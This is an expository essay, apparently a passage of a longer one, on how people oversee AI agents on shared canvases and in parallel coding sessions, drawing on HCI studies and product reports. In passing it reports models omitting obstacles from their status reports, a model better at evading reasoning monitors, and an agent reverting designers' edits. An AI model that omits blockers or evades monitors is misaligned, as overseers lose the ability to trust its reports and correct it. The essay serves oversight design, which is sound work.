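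An outline works only if the operator can see and recognise the object. *CanvasObs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that edit whiteboard objects by identifier, using a kit from the software company tldraw. One task was to move the blue chart out of a stack of completely overlapping drafts. A cursor over that stack would look correct even if the agent had chosen the wrong draft. In another task, the target was one of three notes outside the visible area. All three had the same wording and appearance, but only one was editable.

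The agents moved exactly the right objects in 16.5% of 600 trials when they had a screenshot and the kit's usual summary of the shapes. When they also had a structured description of covered and off-screen objects, the rate rose to 48.3%. Xu and colleagues chose configurations in which the usual information was inadequate and switched off the models' optional reasoning, so these rates aren't typical. Even when agents with the extra description picked the right objects, they put them in the right place, intact and without overlaps, only 53% of the time. A legible cursor can therefore show an operator which object an agent will change without showing that the change will go wrong.

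The order of an agent's actions can also reveal its purpose when there is no path to follow. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) is part of a line of research that extends legibility from motion to plans, choosing actions that help an observer recognise the goal. For example, an agent might be about to restyle a price table or replace it. If it first copies the prices, the operator can't tell which, because both jobs might start that way, but if it first draws an empty table next to the old one, replacement is much more likely. An agent has no reason to put the revealing step first unless someone designs it to, and the most revealing order may not be the most efficient.

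### Pointing things out

A cursor resting on a banner can also mean that the agent is reading it, preparing to change it or trying to draw attention to it, and showing the cursor's path wouldn't settle which. People at a table make their meaning clear by pointing and speaking at the same time. Tim Gilboy, a product manager at tldraw, argued in *Agents can’t point* (2026) that people and agents can't do this with each other, because most people talk to an agent in a chat window separate from the work, where words such as "this" and "here" refer to nothing. To get one shape changed, a person can describe it, hope that the software passes on what they have selected, or send the whole document and rely on the model to identify the shape.

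tldraw first let agents leave notes and shapes on the canvas, but nobody could tell who had written which note, there was nowhere to reply, and someone had to delete them all before exporting the work. Gilboy now uses ordinary comments, which the software stores separately from the drawing and pins to an object. In one case, Claude put a screenshot of tldraw's website on a canvas and pinned a comment to a banner aimed at developers. Gilboy replied underneath, asking whether the banner could appear only to people who had logged in, and Claude changed the code. Neither of them had to describe the banner.

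This is a company's account of its own product, with no measurements. Still, unlike a live cursor, a pinned comment identifies the object, explains the point in words and stays there until the operator has time for it. But the operator has to read each comment, and Gilboy mentions that the agent could leave dozens on one screenshot.

A pin on one view of the work may have no counterpart in another. *ABRA* (2026) describes a prototype that handles this by giving people and agents shared references to the underlying objects. In its demonstration, one user and three agents analyse the football World Cup, and each team and player keeps the same identity in a table, a tournament bracket, a gallery and a set of notes. An agent could refer to a team in the bracket and the user could find the same team in the table. People can also communicate by changing these views directly, though an agent rejects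 a link in the bracket that breaks the rules of the tournament.

### Does the agent have a goal to infer?

Everything above assumes that an agent's actions have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, you could try to predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is far more practical to assume that the computer wants to win and look for the best move.

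By that standard, an operator who asks an agent for a price table is reasonable to expect it to fill in the empty cells. The expectation will usually be correct, and no operator could derive it from the model's numerical weights. The legibility formula relies on much the same assumption, that the mover pursues its goal efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people also make this assumption about robots.

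People may misread an agent's movements by interpreting them as they would a person's. We read a pause as doubt and a deletion as a slip or a change of mind, because in people they usually are. In the logs for *FP-Agent*, the agent Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent. *FP-Agent* suggests that Skyvern may have been trying out several versions from the language model, but this is a guess. Another agent, Manus, pressed "delete" before it had typed anything, perhaps to make sure the field was empty. For any text longer than 20 characters, Skyvern's code inserts everything except the last 20 at once and then types those 20 key by key, so an observer might wrongly think that the agent was taking particular care over the ending.

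Agents can also differ from people in the goals they choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes an exploratory experiment in which GPT-5.4 used the same kind of web interface as a human participant. Its goal choices differed from people's on every measure except the preference for certain screen positions. It tended to repeat goals and actions whether or not they had worked. We tend to assume that a colleague who keeps returning to the same table is making progress. An operator who assumes the same of an agent may leave it alone when it is stuck.

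Shortcuts are harder to detect because they look like ordinary progress. Suppose an agent has to make a price table fit on a phone screen, and it deletes the widest column to do so. Its cursor goes to the correct table and starts at the right edge. Each step fits the operator's goal until the column disappears.

Dennett's position allows for such cases. If we can no longer predict what a system does by treating it as rational, we can go back to asking how it works, as we do when a chess program crashes. So the two sides disagree less about whether agents have goals than about which human expectations to keep. Expecting an agent to work on its assigned task seems reasonable, as long as the operator checks how it did the work. Reading anything into the way its cursor moves has much less support. None of these studies ran the proper test, which would be to ask people what an agent will do next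 and then check their answers.

### Labels, plans and logs

Stating the agent's purpose in words can avoid much of this guesswork. In the canvas agent that Son and colleagues built for Figma, the model writes a short progress message when it chooses an operation, and the message appears with the floating character. Such a message can appear before any movement, and a written plan can cover the next ten steps as well as the current one.

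The scoring example shows how useful a label is. Suppose the label names the right one of two objects nine times in ten, and the operator trusts it exactly that much. When the label is right, the operator gives the true target a probability of .9 from the start, so the score is .90, slightly better than the careful path. When the label is wrong, the operator gives the true target a probability of only .1 throughout, so the score is .10, much worse than the .50 for no cue. The average is still .82, but the operator is 90% confident in the wrong object when they ought to step in.

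A label can also be accurate but omit something the operator needs to know. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers such omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce them, so designers have some influence, but status reports do not necessarily become more complete as models improve.

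OpenAI didn't test labels beside cursors, so the omission rate on a canvas could be quite different. A label could still omit a problem, though. For example, it might read "Updating prices" when the price list is missing and the agent is filling the table with estimates. The operator would glance over, see the right agent at the right table with a sensible label, and go back to working on the headline.

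Labels that the software builds from logged actions would help here. The log would contain the failed attempt to open the price list, whether or not the agent mentioned it. A simple rule could put "price list not found" next to the agent's own "Updating prices", so the operator would see the conflict without reading the log or the table. The software can also count the changed cells and name the objects without relying on the agent's account. In a position paper, *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) propose a similar division of labour, in which a separate agent records who contributed what and where it came from. They illustrate the idea with a financial analyst's work but don't test it.

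Logs reveal little about why an agent acts. *FP-Agent* recorded every keystroke and still could not determine for certain why Skyvern kept deleting its text. A second model could try to infer the reason by reading the agent's reasoning, but that isn't fully dependable either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It therefore seems sensible to label any reason the agent gives as its own statement and keep it visibly separate from what the software has recorded.

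Most log labels also describe commands that have already run, so they come too late to prevent anything. But the software could label a command it has received and not yet carried out. The command already specifies the object and the operation, so the software could show "About to delete: old price list" without asking the agent for an explanation. This is compatible with *From Artifacts to Coordination* (2026), a study of how groups develop ideas on shared canvases, which warns against replacing legible human action with opaque automated change. It proposes that the canvas attribute automated changes clearly and let people accept or revise them. Waiting for a person's response suits deletions and other actions that are worth delaying anyway. The operator would know what was about to be deleted, but would still have to remember whether anyone needed it.

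## Watching several agents at once

A label such as "About to delete: old price list" gives the operator a few seconds to object. That may be enough with one agent on the page, but with three, the label can appear while the operator is reading what another agent is doing, or two screens below the part they are looking at. Each extra agent demands more of the operator's attention because it adds marks to the view and reasons to look up.

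### Cursors outside the view

In the designs by Neogy and colleagues, marks drawn over the work could already crowd a chart. Spreading the agents out relieves the crowding but puts many of them off the screen. In the pipeline experiment by Gutwin and Greenberg, each person could see about a sixteenth of the canvas at a time. If three agents were working at random places on a canvas that size, the chance that none of them was in view would be (15/16)³, or about 82%. With ten agents it would still be about 52%, so an operator who relied on cursors alone would see none of them more than half the time.

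Zooming out brings every cursor into view but shrinks the headline to a quarter of its width. Agents don't work in random places, and an operator sees more of them when they work near the headline, where their movements are also most distracting.

### Following dots and judging work

People can follow only a limited number of moving objects at once, even when every cursor is on the screen. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, ran the first formal test of this. Participants tracked one to five of ten crosses that moved around a screen for 7 to 15 seconds. They had to keep their eyes on a square in the middle, and an eye-tracker was used to check that they did. They pressed a key when one of their own crosses flashed and ignored flashes from the rest. According to *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool*, errors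 rose from 2% with one cross to 14% with five.

Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that people can keep track of several positions at once. They calculated that jumping quickly from one cross to the next would give no more than about 40% accuracy on some of their displays, and participants reached 87%. This suggests that an operator could use cursors to keep a rough sense of where several agents are without looking at each in turn, although the participants had nothing else to do for those 15 seconds.

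The number of moving objects a person can track at once now seems to fall as the objects move faster, though early researchers thought the limit was four. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* reports that people can follow as many as eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one very fast one. Crowding also makes tracking harder, because people confuse a target with something that passes close to it.

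The limit drops further when people need to know which object is which. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) puts it at three or four objects followed as a set, but only one or two when the viewer must also remember each one's identity or history. This is probably because the viewer has to keep matching each identity to its new position, one object at a time. In an experiment by Pylyshyn, reported in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, people were 70% accurate at tracking the targets after ten seconds but only 30% accurate at saying which target was which.

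An operator needs to know which agent is which, because the three agents have different jobs. Coloured cursors help, since anyone who loses the green agent can look for green, but they may not remove the problem completely. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which people told to concentrate on positions became worse at keeping track of identities, even though the identities stayed visible until the test. Unlike wandering crosses, agents' cursors often sit still between actions, which makes them easier to follow, and then jump, which can make the viewer lose track of them.

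The bigger difference is that an operator who knows where all the agents are still has to check their work for mistakes, while someone tracking four crosses only has to know where they are. Checking a price against a price list takes reading, and people can't read a price table and a phone layout at the same time the way they can follow two crosses. So the finding that people can track about four objects is no reason to think they can supervise four agents.

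### How many agents fit into an operator's time

Research on supervising robots offers a better starting point, because it counts minutes of attention. A robot can work alone for a while before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and this period is its neglect time. The operator then needs some interaction time to put it right or give it new instructions. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working acceptably, is:

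fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work unattended for 6 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. During those 6 minutes, the operator can spend 2 minutes on each of three other agents. Counting the first agent, fan-out is 6 ÷ 2 + 1, or 4.

A fuller version of the formula adds waiting to the interaction time. If each interaction comes with one minute of waiting, fan-out is 6 ÷ (2 + 1) + 1, or 3. The formula treats that minute as lost to the operator as well as the agent. This is right if the operator spends it finding the correct window and recalling what the agent was doing, but not if the operator keeps writing while the agent sits idle.

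The formula assumes that the operator knows when each agent needs attention. In the example, each agent gets its 2 minutes of attention as soon as its 6 minutes are up. An operator can see that a robot is stuck when it has stopped in front of a wall, but an agent that enters the wrong price in the first row moves on to the second, and its cursor looks the same as before.

It also leaves the operator no time for their own task, because four agents at 2 minutes each take up the whole 8-minute cycle in which an agent works and receives attention. To work out how much time fewer agents would leave, we can assume that they need attention at evenly spaced moments.

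| Agents | Time for own work, no waiting | Length of each stretch | Time for own work, 1 minute of waiting | Length of each stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of every 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 of every 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 4 of every 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 of every 9 minutes | 1½ minutes |
| 3 | 2 of every 8 minutes | 40 seconds | None | – |
| 4 | None | – | More than the operator can handle | – |

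With three agents, the operator in theory has a quarter of the time for the headline, but only in 40-second stretches. That is probably too short to write anything, since the operator would spend part of each stretch remembering where the last sentence was heading. Several agents would also sometimes need the operator at once, which would make the free stretches longer but keep some agents waiting.

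These inputs are invented but fairly close to real ones. The average request in the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected took 4.3 minutes. If a developer then needed 2 minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, fan-out would be about 3. This estimate is generous because neglect time ends when the work stops being acceptable, which can be well before the agent stops working.

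### Three fairies on a canvas

In December 2025, the whiteboard company tldraw ran a one-month experiment called Fairydraw, which gave each user three agents drawn as small animated fairies. In *Bringing AI to the Canvas*, tldraw's chief executive, Steve Ruiz, describes them as virtual collaborators that could work with the user and the user's colleagues and coordinate with one another on large tasks.

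tldraw's previous agent had worked from a sidebar. In a talk published as AI Engineer's *Agents on the Canvas in tldraw* (2026), Ruiz says that using it felt like handing over the keyboard. The fairies instead appeared on the canvas at the place where they were working. A second talk, in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), explains that they began as a way of showing where the agents were, which ones existed and which was which. Users could change a fairy's hat or the length of its legs to tell it from the others. Its animation showed whether it was thinking, reviewing or working. Users could also pick the fairies up and throw them around, and a fairy held for too long began to panic.

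A user could give each fairy a separate request, such as adding a hat to a cat that another fairy was also working on. For a joint request, the user selected all three. One became the leader, looked over the canvas, wrote a to-do list and assigned the tasks. The other two drew, and the leader checked whether the result was correct and complete. Ruiz explains that agents are more or less blind while they work, so they are likely to duplicate each other's work without a shared plan. The leader also takes over some of the user's supervision, but the user then depends on one agent's judgement of the other two.

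Ruiz followed the fairies mainly by looking at them. In the AI Engineer talk, Ruiz began to explain what the leader was doing, then realised that the leader was a different fairy, even though there were only three and Ruiz had drawn all the characters. This was a single slip in a live demonstration, but it fits the finding that remembering which object is which is harder than seeing where they all are.

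Later in the talk, Ruiz asked the fairies to draw the screens for an e-book app and moved on to another topic. After about a minute and a half, Ruiz glanced back, saw the screens taking shape and kept talking. Ruiz could tell from the glance that work was under way, but not whether the screens matched the long description on the canvas.

The company's drawing software also lets you follow human collaborators more closely, as tldraw's *User following* describes. Clicking a name in the People menu moves your view to that person's cursor and briefly highlights it. A button beside the name makes your view follow theirs continuously, until you pan or zoom. The talks don't show anyone following a fairy this way, but it would suit agents that are off the screen. For an operator with other work, the view would need to return to where it was when following ends. It currently stays where the other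 person was, so the operator would have to find the way back to the headline. In the charts by Neogy and colleagues, the old view returns automatically when a viewer finishes peeking.

Fairydraw was a product trial without controlled measurements. It shows that people can put three visible agents on a canvas and give them joint work, but not that users noticed more or were less distracted than they would have been with a plain list of three names. Characters that are fun to watch may even distract someone who is trying to do other work. Ruiz also described ten people sharing a canvas with three fairies each. With 30 fairies, most of the movement each person sees would come from other people's fairies.

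### How developers keep track of several agents

The evidence on coding agents is better, though these agents usually work in separate terminal windows with no cursor to follow. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people from their own research organisation at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. The interviewees estimated that they did about 45% of their coding with parallel agents, 49% with a single agent and 6% with none. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. One handed small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

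They had started running several agents to fill the time they spent waiting for one to finish, but the extra agents took up that time and sometimes more. One developer who ran five or six at once reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another said that several sessions at a time soon left your brain "fried". By the formula, these people had reached their fan-out, and anyone who had hoped to work on a headline while waiting would no longer have had time for it.

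Ten of the 14 people arranged their screens to check every session at a glance. Five of those ten split the main screen among two to four sessions, which made each window so small that details were easy to miss. Another three of the ten kept one main session at full size with the others beside it, much like a screen with the operator's headline in the main area and agents at the edge. The remaining four of the 14 gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

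Interviewees couldn't reliably keep track of several agents by glancing at them. One interviewee managing three sessions sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. Others watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop, and occasionally found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Interviewees acted on four signals: an agent had finished, had a question, had hit an error or was taking unusually long. They most often missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response.

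Much of what helped happened before the agents started. Eleven interviewees divided the work so that no agent would touch another's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Long and colleagues group the developers' practices into planning the work, isolating the agents from one another, logging what happened, observing progress, and triaging (deciding which agent needs attention first). Cursors help only with observing, and perhaps a little with triaging.

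### Sixteen developers, with and without a dashboard

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which adds three tools to a developer's usual coding software. A planner reads the list of tasks, works out which ones depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger records and summarises each session. A dashboard shows a card for every task, in columns for tasks that are done, running or next.

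A running agent's card is blue and shows a one-line summary of what the agent is doing. When an agent has a question, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. One click takes the developer to the right terminal to answer it. A green card means the agent has reported that it is finished. The planner also stars any task that is holding up the next one.

In August 2026, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot, most of them fairly new to parallel coding. Each worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, using ParallelPilot for one and ordinary GitHub Copilot sessions for the other. The researchers varied the order. Each app had six tasks, or tickets, and developers had up to 20 minutes to complete them. Two tickets changed the same file, two depended on each other and two could be done separately. Without ParallelPilot, developers could still open several sessions,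 take notes and ask Copilot for a plan.

In the table below, the first three rows come from recordings and logs, and the rest are ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary sessions | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed attention | 3.63 | 6.19 |
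| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot than in ordinary sessions, and 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets, compared with 8 in ordinary sessions. They ran about one more agent at their busiest moment, found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them, and said that switching between sessions disrupted their focus less. Fourteen preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup.

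Perceived control and success in redirecting agents hardly changed, and neither difference was statistically significant. Operators can evidently know that an agent needs help without knowing how to help it. The rating for knowing what each agent was working on rose by about a point, but the increase just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. This exception is interesting because an agent's current activity is what a cursor shows best.

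The speed result comes from participants who didn't have to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the code, but nobody measured how well participants could verify it. An operator responsible for the work would also need time to check it. If checking added 2 minutes to each interaction in the earlier example, fan-out would fall from 4 to 2.5. The rise from 2.31 to 3.25 agents likewise measures how many agents people ran, which may be more than they could keep working acceptably.

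Two features of the study's design probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Participants who finished all six tickets early had no more to complete. Also, six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned from it to their ordinary sessions, for example by asking which tickets would change the same file.

The study doesn't show which of the three tools produced the gains. Developers who felt their planning had improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed, while better monitoring was associated with feeling more efficient. Long and colleagues call these correlations preliminary. If they hold up, much of the extra speed came from the planner, and a dashboard alone would make people better informed but not much faster.

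ParallelPilot was also compared with ordinary coding sessions, in which developers had to piece together what was happening from several windows. It wasn't tested against cursors, so the results don't show that a dashboard works better than a cursor. Participants had no task besides the tickets, so they could give the dashboard all the attention they weren't giving to an agent. Their ratings suggest that tracking took less effort with the dashboard, which might leave an operator more room to write, but in this experiment people also ran more agents.

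### Place and state

A cursor shows where an agent is and what it is doing now, while a dashboard shows the agent's state and whether it needs the operator's attention.

| What the operator wants to know | Situated cursor | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Is an agent working near my headline? | Visible at once | Only if the card names the object |
| Which object is it changing? | Visible if the object is on the screen | Only as well as a short summary describes it |
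| Has it finished, or is it stuck? | A still cursor could mean either | Shown directly |
| Does it have a question? | Only if the mark changes in some way | Shown, along with the question |
| What is happening outside my view? | Nothing visible | Same as for any other agent |
| What does one more agent add? | Another mark on top of the work | Another card beside it |

For one agent working close by, the cursor is probably enough. As the number of agents grows, the operator spends less time locating them and more time deciding which one to deal with next, and a cursor helps little with that decision. A dashboard could help, but it takes the operator's eyes off the page, and a card that reads "Adjusting margins" doesn't show that the margins are the ones around the headline.

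Some designs already show both where an agent is and what state it is in. Tech Stackups' *tldraw agent draw* describes a program that runs several drawing jobs on one canvas and labels each "recording", "queued" or "drawing". PartyKit, a developer of software for multi-user apps, suggested in a 2023 design sketch that an AI could move its cursor closer to a passage the more confident it was that it could help. The same sketch has a "cursor park", a corner of the document where idle cursors wait. The park is partly a joke, but it keeps an idle cursor from staying beside the agent's last change, where it would look as if the agent were still working.

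For the operator with a headline and three agents, a combined design could put a short list at the edge of the screen, with a row for each agent showing its colour, its task and one of four states: working, waiting for an answer, stuck, or finished but unchecked. The rows would stay in the same order so the operator could learn where to look. On the canvas, the software would mark only the agents in view, by outlining the object each one is changing. The outlines would appear and fade in place.

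When an agent needed an answer, its row would start moving slightly and slowly and show the question. If two agents were waiting, the list would also show how long each had waited and, like ParallelPilot's star, which one was holding up other work. Clicking a row would take the operator to the agent, and a single key would bring back the headline exactly as it was. With a dozen agents, the list could be kept short by giving each team one row that opens to show its members, but, as with merged edits, this could hide the one agent that had gone wrong.

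A display like this could shorten the time the operator takes to notice and find a waiting agent. It couldn't do much to shorten the 2 minutes the operator needs to judge the work, or to lengthen the time an agent can be trusted alone. In the earlier example, removing the minute of waiting raises the limit from three agents to four. An operator who stays at three gets 2 minutes in every 8 to work on the headline, though still in pieces of 40 seconds.

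The list could make those pieces longer by holding back questions that aren't urgent. Suppose the operator writes the headline for 6 minutes while all three agents work, then spends 6 minutes dealing with them one after another. Half of the operator's time is now an unbroken stretch of writing. Each agent sits idle for 4 minutes in every 12, so the agents get through a third less work than if the operator had answered each of them at once. That loss is acceptable if an agent stops when it has a question, but one that guesses and carries on will do 4 more minutes of work that may be wrong.

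## Conflicting edits and stepping in

While the operator writes undisturbed for six minutes, three agents are editing the same page, and one may change the headline. A situated cursor wouldn't prevent conflicting edits, so the operator can lose the sentence they were writing even with full control of the screen.

### An agent that undid designers' edits

The first Figma agent that Son and colleagues built took spoken requests. Designers could click on an object while speaking to show what "this" meant in a request like "make this larger". The agent then worked in cycles. In each cycle, it chose operations, carried them out, and compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had fulfilled its plan. If it hadn't, it began another cycle, up to a limit of ten. Ten professional designers used it to make one section of a web page in 15 minutes and a whole page in 25, and then gave interviews.

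Watching the agent's steps helped participants plan. All ten said they could anticipate what it would do next. Five noticed that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. Some prepared text for later sections while it worked. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening". These are impressions from a session with no comparison version, but they fit the idea that people can follow an agent's visible work while doing their own.

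The designers also wanted to join in, for example by reusing a half-finished element or changing something to show the agent what they meant. But the agent sometimes reverted their edits, because its before-and-after comparison covered the whole canvas. If a designer shortened a heading while the agent was adding a button, the agent could detect that the heading no longer matched its plan and change it back. Designers who had experiences like this saved their ideas for the interview. Six of the ten said other AI tools had already made them reluctant to interrupt. The study shows that such conflicts discourage people, but Son and colleagues don't report how many edits the agent reverted, so it's unclear how common the conflicts are.

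### How CLEO separates the two

Their second agent, CLEO, tries to work out who changed what. It does this in five steps.

1. When the designer makes a request, a language model compares the canvas with its state at the end of the agent's previous job. The agent was idle in between, so CLEO attributes every difference to the designer.
2. The agent works from a short plan and carries out a batch of operations.
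3. A second module compares what those operations should have produced with what is now on the canvas. It attributes any remaining differences to the designer and summarises the two sets of changes separately.
4. A third module decides whether the designer's changes bear on the plan. Its instructions are to keep the plan exactly as it was unless the designer has contradicted its overall direction or said something new.
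5. The agent begins the next batch with instructions not to delete, revert or "fix" the designer's changes. If the designer has already done part of the job, the agent should do only what remains.

If a designer turns a blue button green, CLEO should keep both the green button and the plan, but it may also need to change the plan if the designer replaces a playful illustration with a sober photograph.

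This protection has gaps. The modules get detailed data only about objects at the top level of the canvas, and according to their instructions, changes to nested objects are harder to detect. Web designs have a lot of nesting, such as a label inside a button inside a card. CLEO also checks for the designer's changes after each batch, and the agent's instructions encourage large batches, so it could probably still overwrite an edit made while a batch was running. Most importantly, the rule about respecting the designer's work is an instruction to a language model, and nothing in the software stops the model from breaking it.

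### What twelve designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve other designers used CLEO for a 30-minute task and a 40-minute task. They could stop it with a button, or call its name and give it further instructions. In a second session, they watched clips of themselves and explained what they had been doing. The researchers divided the recordings into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request.

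| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave it a spoken instruction | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

In about 40% of turns, designers watched the agent for part of the time and left it alone for the rest. In 30% they didn't watch at all, and in 45% they intervened by editing, speaking or stopping the agent. The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn.

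While the agent worked, some designers edited the same object, sometimes to demonstrate a change they wanted it to make elsewhere. Others finished a part it hadn't reached yet, or copied its unfinished work and developed the copy themselves. Designers intervened in 15.3% of turns because the quality of the agent's work had dropped and in 10.6% because the agent had misunderstood the task, but also in 14.5% because they wanted to see or use a result sooner.

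Designers stopped watching the agent when their own task was much more important than the agent's and needed their full concentration. When the two tasks were about equally important, they watched and mostly intervened by speaking. When they had nothing else to do, they worked directly on the agent's objects. As their own work progressed and became less pressing, they began to look at the agent again. Four designers said they had noticed something they could have corrected but left it, because they had their own work to do and correcting the agent felt like a burden.

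The more an operator cares about the headline, the more they resemble the designers who stopped watching, and a better cursor doesn't help someone who isn't looking. CLEO may keep the headline safe during that time, but the operator would not notice the agent's own mistakes.

The study tested only CLEO, with no control group doing the same tasks with the first agent or a hidden one, and the researchers didn't count how many edits CLEO overwrote. The percentages therefore describe how these twelve people worked but don't show that CLEO's protection made them more willing to step in. The finding about importance is based on the designers' explanations of their own behaviour. The designers and CLEO were also working on the same design project, so someone with an unrelated task might watch the agent even less.

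### Four ways to protect the operator's edits

CLEO gives the person priority and relies on the agent to respect that priority. Software can also lock what the operator is editing, or give each agent its own copy or its own pointer and keyboard.

| Method | What happens if an agent tries to change the headline | Cost in shared visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for the operator | The agent should notice the operator's version and keep it | None |
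| Lock | The software refuses the change | None |
| Separate copies | The agent changes its own copy, and someone settles any conflict later | The operator doesn't see the agent's work arrive on the page |
| Separate input | Nothing prevents it if both are editing the same document | The agent often works in windows the operator can't see |

A lock is more dependable than an instruction because it works even if the agent's judgement is poor, but it is hard to decide how much to lock and for how long. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a lock on a whole computer that stops two Claude sessions from controlling the screen at once. The first session to use the screen keeps the lock until it exits, even if it finished its task long before, and any other session that tries to use the screen gets an error message. A lock on just a headline could end a minute after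 the operator's last keystroke, but it wouldn't stop an agent from making the text unreadable by changing the background to the same colour.

Four of the designers in the CLEO study suggested a less strict option, in which they could move the agent's character away from their part of the canvas to make it work elsewhere. This would be easy to understand at a glance, though the software would still have to enforce the boundary.

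Separate copies are common in programming, and nobody can overwrite anyone else's work while the copies remain separate. In Anthropic's *Desktop application*, each coding session gets its own copy of a project that uses Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes the same arrangement as an option. The designers who developed copies of CLEO's unfinished work made theirs by hand, much as viewers fork a colleague's chart.

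Separate copies keep the operator and the agents from overwriting each other, but their changes can still conflict when someone merges the copies. The software may miss some of these conflicts. For example, the operator might write the headline "Plans from $9 a month" while an agent, in its own copy, raises the price of the cheapest plan to $12. The two changes are in different places, so Git can combine them without a warning, and the page then contradicts itself. On a shared canvas, the operator might have seen the price change while still writing the headline.

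Even in a shared copy, software can at least detect that two parties have edited the same file. If a file has changed since the user opened it, Anthropic's editor warns the user and offers to override the new version or discard the user's edits. The warning prevents either version from being lost unnoticed, but it comes after the conflict, so the operator still has to choose between them.

### Working in the background

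Separate input addresses a different conflict, that of an agent taking over the pointer while the operator is using it. *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, 2026) reported on 3 September that Claude could now work in the background on Mac. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that on macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows without taking over the user's pointer or keyboard. It "generally waits" while the user is typing, and it asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. Users can also choose a setting that lets it take over the screen. Anthropic's two other pages describe a mode that hides the user's other windows while Claude works, so the operator's experience depends on the product and its settings.

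In its background mode, Claude should mostly leave the operator in control of the view. A separate pointer also leaves the operator's mouse free, but it doesn't prevent conflicting edits. If the operator and the agent both have the same web page open for editing, for example, having two pointers doesn't determine whose headline is kept. OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises people who want to keep browsing while Codex uses a browser to have Codex use a different browser from their own.

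Background work is also easy to miss. MacStories reported that Codex's cursors don't bring an app to the foreground when an agent uses it. This avoids interrupting the operator, but they won't see the cursor or the result unless they check the app. Changes that Codex makes through desktop apps may also not appear in its review pane until the app has saved them and the project tracks the file.

On a shared canvas, it is probably best to lock the object the operator is editing and let the agents work in view everywhere else. Large experiments could go into separate copies. Nobody has compared these methods with the same people and agents, so this judgement is based only on their design.

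### Where checking breaks down

Protecting the headline from conflicting edits doesn't ensure that the price table is correct. To prevent harm from an agent's mistake, the operator has to see the change, recognize that it's wrong, and correct it before it matters. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Developers using ParallelPilot, for example, found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them but felt hardly any more in control.

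*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied these steps by asking 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a mistake that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent mistake that the tests didn't detect. The order varied between participants. They knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded their heart rate, and the software logged their typing, cursor movements and conversations with the agent.

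One silent mistake resembled the operator's price table. The agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its program ignored refunds. Repeating the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent mistakes.

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
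|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more mistakes by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. The largest drop is between the first two rows. People rarely skipped checking, but they often checked in a way that couldn't have found the problem, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases they misread evidence that was on the screen, and in four more they knew something was wrong but failed to fix it.

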